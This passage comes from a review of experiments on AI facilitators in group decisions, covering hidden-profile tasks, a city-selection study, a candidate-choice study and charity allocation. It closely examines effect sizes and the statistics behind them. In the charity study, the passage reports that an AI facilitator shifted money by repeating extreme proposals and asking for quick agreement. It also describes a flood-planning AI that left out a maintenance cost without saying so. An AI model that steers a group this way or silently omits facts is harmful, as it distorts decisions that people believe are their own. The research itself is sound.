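Studies of individuals also suggest that people can rely more on early advice without making better decisions. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, people tried to predict whether game-show contestants would cooperate. They relied more on an algorithm's prediction when they saw it before the video than after it. But in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made better diagnoses when the AI's advice came afterwards. Those physicians had studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

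*Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions in teams, found that earlier access to an AI assistant changed how much teams later relied on it and what they asked it to do. If the same happened in the flood town, giving panels the AI in the morning instead of the afternoon would change which facts it supplied later in the day, so the effect of timing would include some effect of information selection.

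### More facts, but no better decisions

An AI can also affect which facts a group hears by getting members to share the facts they have. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each positive fact counts as +1 and each negative one as −1, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0 across all 30 facts. However, the researchers divided the facts among the members so that Myloria looked best to each of them.

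Some groups had no facilitator, and others saw a single reminder to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either GPT-4o or another recruited participant who was not a professional. Neither had information about the cities. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

| Condition | Extra facts discussed, compared with no facilitation | Groups whose discussed facts favoured Eldoron | Groups that chose Eldoron |
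|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitation | – | 60% | 31% |
| One reminder | 1.3 | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 0.4 | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 2.9 | 63% | 23% |

Only the AI significantly increased the number of facts that groups discussed, probably in part because it drew in members who would otherwise have added nothing. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of those without a facilitator. Groups with the AI discussed 1.6 more facts than groups with the reminder.

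The choices didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. The 95% interval for the AI's effect on choosing Eldoron, compared with no facilitation, runs from about −23 to +6 percentage points, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

Most groups that failed to choose Eldoron had shared enough facts to favour it. With the AI, the facts that came up favoured Eldoron in 63% of groups, but only 23% chose it. Members seem to have given more weight to facts about Myloria, the city that had looked best to all of them at the start. The odds of choosing Eldoron over Myloria were about half as large when Myloria's score in the discussion was one point higher, but only about 50% larger when Eldoron's score was one point higher. These are associations, since the researchers didn't assign which facts came up, and some groups may have had good reasons to weigh the facts unequally.

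### The same kind of help, with more correct votes

Córdova and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with the candidates in the table at the start of this section. Their AI facilitator didn't know the candidates' ratings either. Whenever a member posted a message, one copy of GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, to encourage a quiet member and to argue against an emerging agreement. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, another copy wrote the message. In some groups the facilitator wrote to everyone, and in others each member had their own facilitator, whose messages only that member saw.

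Of the 46 groups in each condition, 15 (32.6%) made the correct decision without a facilitator, compared with 26 (56.5%) in each of the private and public facilitation conditions. When the two kinds of facilitation are combined, the gain is 24 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 41 points. That interval falls just outside the range in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the different results.

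The candidate task may have been easier. One member in each group started out with reason to prefer the right candidate, whereas nobody in the city task did. Córdova and colleagues also told people exactly how to identify the best candidate.

The two experiments also defined a correct decision differently. Alsobay and colleagues used the choice that most members reported, while Córdova and colleagues required all three members to vote for the right candidate. An AI that only persuaded the last dissenter would therefore have no effect on the result in the city task but could produce a "correct decision" in the candidate task. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous voting imply these numbers of groups:

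| Vote | No facilitation | Private facilitator | Public facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Facilitation greatly increased agreement, including agreement on wrong candidates. Among unanimous groups, 65% were right without a facilitator, 70% with a private one and 68% with a public one. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because facilitation changed which groups became unanimous, and the extra ones may have found the task harder. But it suggests that much of the gain came from getting members to agree.

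The flood panels decide by majority, so a change from 13 votes to 25 would not alter their decisions. We can't tell how a majority rule would have affected the results of the candidate task, because we don't know how the split groups voted. If two members chose the right candidate in every split group without a facilitator and in no split group with a private facilitator, private facilitation would have lowered accuracy under a majority rule by 26 points. If they did so in every split group with a private facilitator and in none without a facilitator, it would have raised accuracy by 43 points.

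In the city task, by contrast, about 90% of groups were unanimous across the four conditions, which left facilitation little room to increase agreement.

### Did the private facts produce the gain?

The AI may have increased correct votes by getting members to reveal more private facts. Of the six private facts about the right candidate, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without a facilitator, 1.9 with a private one and 2.3 with a public one. Only the public facilitator's increase was significant, in a one-tailed test (p = 0.014). The difference between public and private facilitation wasn't significant (p = 0.084), so the experiment doesn't establish that public facilitation revealed more facts.

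Accuracy was the same under both, so private facts are an incomplete explanation. Córdova and colleagues also report how many members of each group could have identified the right candidate by the end, using their own information and what others had said. The table shows how many of those groups voted correctly.

| Members who could identify the right candidate | No facilitation | Private facilitator | Public facilitator |
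|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| One | 5 of 20 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 18 |
| Two or three | 9 of 18 | 11 of 13 | 16 of 23 |

We can use these figures for a rough mediation analysis. Suppose that unfacilitated groups had been as well informed as those with the public facilitator, but had voted correctly as often as unfacilitated groups with the same level of information. Their accuracy would be

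$$\frac{5 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + 18 \times \tfrac{5}{20} + 23 \times \tfrac{9}{18}}{46} \approx 36\%$$

This is 3.5 points above the actual 32.6%, so better information would account for 3.5 of the 24 points. If we instead use the accuracy of groups with the public facilitator, the figure is 2 points. The same calculations for the private facilitator give slightly negative numbers.

Some of these cells contain only five or six groups, so the estimates are very imprecise. They also require the ignorability assumption for the mediator, which could easily fail. For example, more capable or careful groups may both share more facts and use them better. Some group members may also have missed facts that others mentioned in the chat.

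If the low estimates are right, the facilitators mostly helped groups use the information they already had. The summaries are one plausible reason. The AI's instructions included an example summary that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, the number that determines the correct choice, so a member who had lost track could read the count. Facilitated groups also wrote nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, although this could be a result of finding the answer rather than a cause.

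The experiment can't separate these explanations because the AI chose the content and timing of its messages together. It was more likely to summarize when the group had several ratings to keep track of, and more likely to argue against the leading candidate when members agreed quickly. If groups with late summaries did better than groups with early ones, the reason might be the timing, the larger number of facts in a late summary, or whatever in the chat had triggered it.

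Private and public facilitation also differ in more than their audience. The AI's encouragement to contribute reached 22% of participants with private facilitators and 59% with public ones, mainly because everyone in the group could see a public message. Arguments against the emerging choice reached 56% with private facilitators and 76% with public ones. The private facilitator also had instructions to base those arguments on the facts each member held. Two facilitators can therefore produce the same number of correct votes in different ways.

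### An AI that holds some of the facts

In the city and candidate tasks, the AI had no decisive facts of its own. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, ran an exploratory experiment with 81 teams (215 people). Some teams had a ChatGPT-based member with all the relevant facts, others had one with only some of them, and the rest worked without AI.

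Teams with the fully informed AI made more accurate decisions than human teams did, while teams with the partly informed AI did not. This looks like an effect of selection, since an AI can't share a fact it doesn't have. But people also trusted the partly informed AI less and used its information less well. If they noticed that it lacked some facts and then ignored the useful ones it had, part of the effect came from their opinion of the AI.

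A town should therefore be cautious about testing selection by taking documents away from its AI. The flood AI left out the maintenance cost and gave no sign that anything was missing. If an AI without the documents answered "I have no information about that", it would also leave out the cost, but the panel would know to ask somebody else.

### Facilitators that changed where money went

Hidden-profile tasks have a correct answer, so researchers can measure whether an AI made a group's decision better. The vote on a flood barrier is more like the task in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), where groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. The study had 879 observations from 846 people because a few took part twice. In each of three rounds, every group discussed three of nine charities, and the groups' choices determined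 how the researchers gave away $7,200.

The larger of the two studies had 225 groups. Every group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarized members' views, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as off-topic chat or agreement without reasons. The main outcome was how much closer members' preferred allocations became after five minutes of discussion. On a 100-point scale, agreement rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summarizing AI and 7.1 with the problem-spotting AI. These differences weren't significant. Agreement was usually high by the end even without help, so there was little room for improvement.

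Yet the facilitators seemed to change where some of the money went. Compared with having no facilitator, people gave the Global Fund for Women an average of 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. A town that monitored only how well its panels agreed would miss such a shift.

Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons. If the facilitators had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 60%. The paper mentions no correction for this and calls the analysis exploratory. However, both shifts have p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant even after a strict correction for 18 comparisons.

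The unit of analysis could be a bigger problem. Each charity came up once per group, so each condition had about 75 groups, or 225 people, per charity. Members of a group usually ended up with similar allocations, so if the test treated every person as independent, its standard errors could be too small by a factor of up to √3. Correcting by the full √3 would raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06, so it would be worth repeating the test on group averages before relying on the result.

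Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators influenced allocations by repeating members' more extreme proposals, which made those proposals seem more legitimate. In one discussion from the smaller study, a member suggested giving two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another had proposed giving the animal charities 50% each. The AI repeated both proposals, described the group's preference for animals as strong, and soon asked whether everyone would accept the 50-50 split, which left nothing for the orphans' charity. It also invited members to argue for giving the orphans' charity a small share.

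This exchange shows how easily the channels combine in live facilitation. The AI chose which proposal to repeat, described the preference in strong terms and asked for agreement while two members were leaning the same way. Repetition can explain why the women's charity lost money on average only if the facilitators repeated low proposals for it more often than high ones.

Comparing the two facilitators doesn't separate the channels either, because they followed different rules for what to say and each decided when to speak. The summarizing one wrote 4.3 messages per round with 186 words in total, and the problem-spotting one wrote 3.9 with 120 words. The extra 1.7 points that the women's charity lost with the problem-spotting facilitator could come from its questions, their wording, their timing or chance.

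Participants' impressions wouldn't be enough to show how a facilitator affected the discussion. Many said they preferred having one because it made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were no more evenly spread among members than before.

### Separating the moment from the message

None of these experiments assigns wording, facts and timing separately. Researchers could start with a 2×2 experiment on facilitation, in which the AI either decides when to speak or follows a fixed schedule, and either responds to the conversation or sends a standard reminder. Córdova and colleagues' system would make this fairly easy, because one copy of the model already decides whether to intervene and another writes the message.

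A micro-randomized trial could go further by randomly choosing whether to send each message immediately or three minutes later. Summaries are difficult to delay, however, because the original text would leave out anything members had said in the meantime, and updating it would change the facts along with the timing. Standard reminders avoid this problem, as do facts fixed in advance, like the three in Yan and Gurkan's experiment. To add wording as a third factor, researchers could prepare two versions of each fixed fact and check them before any group meets.

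The main obstacle is the number of groups the 2×2 experiment would need. Suppose that choosing the right moment and responding to the conversation each raised the rate of correct decisions by 12 points, half the gain that Córdova and colleagues found. If about half of the decisions were correct, the experiment would need roughly 540 groups for 80% power to detect either effect, and about 2,200 to detect an interaction of the same size. The largest experiment described in this section had 281 groups.
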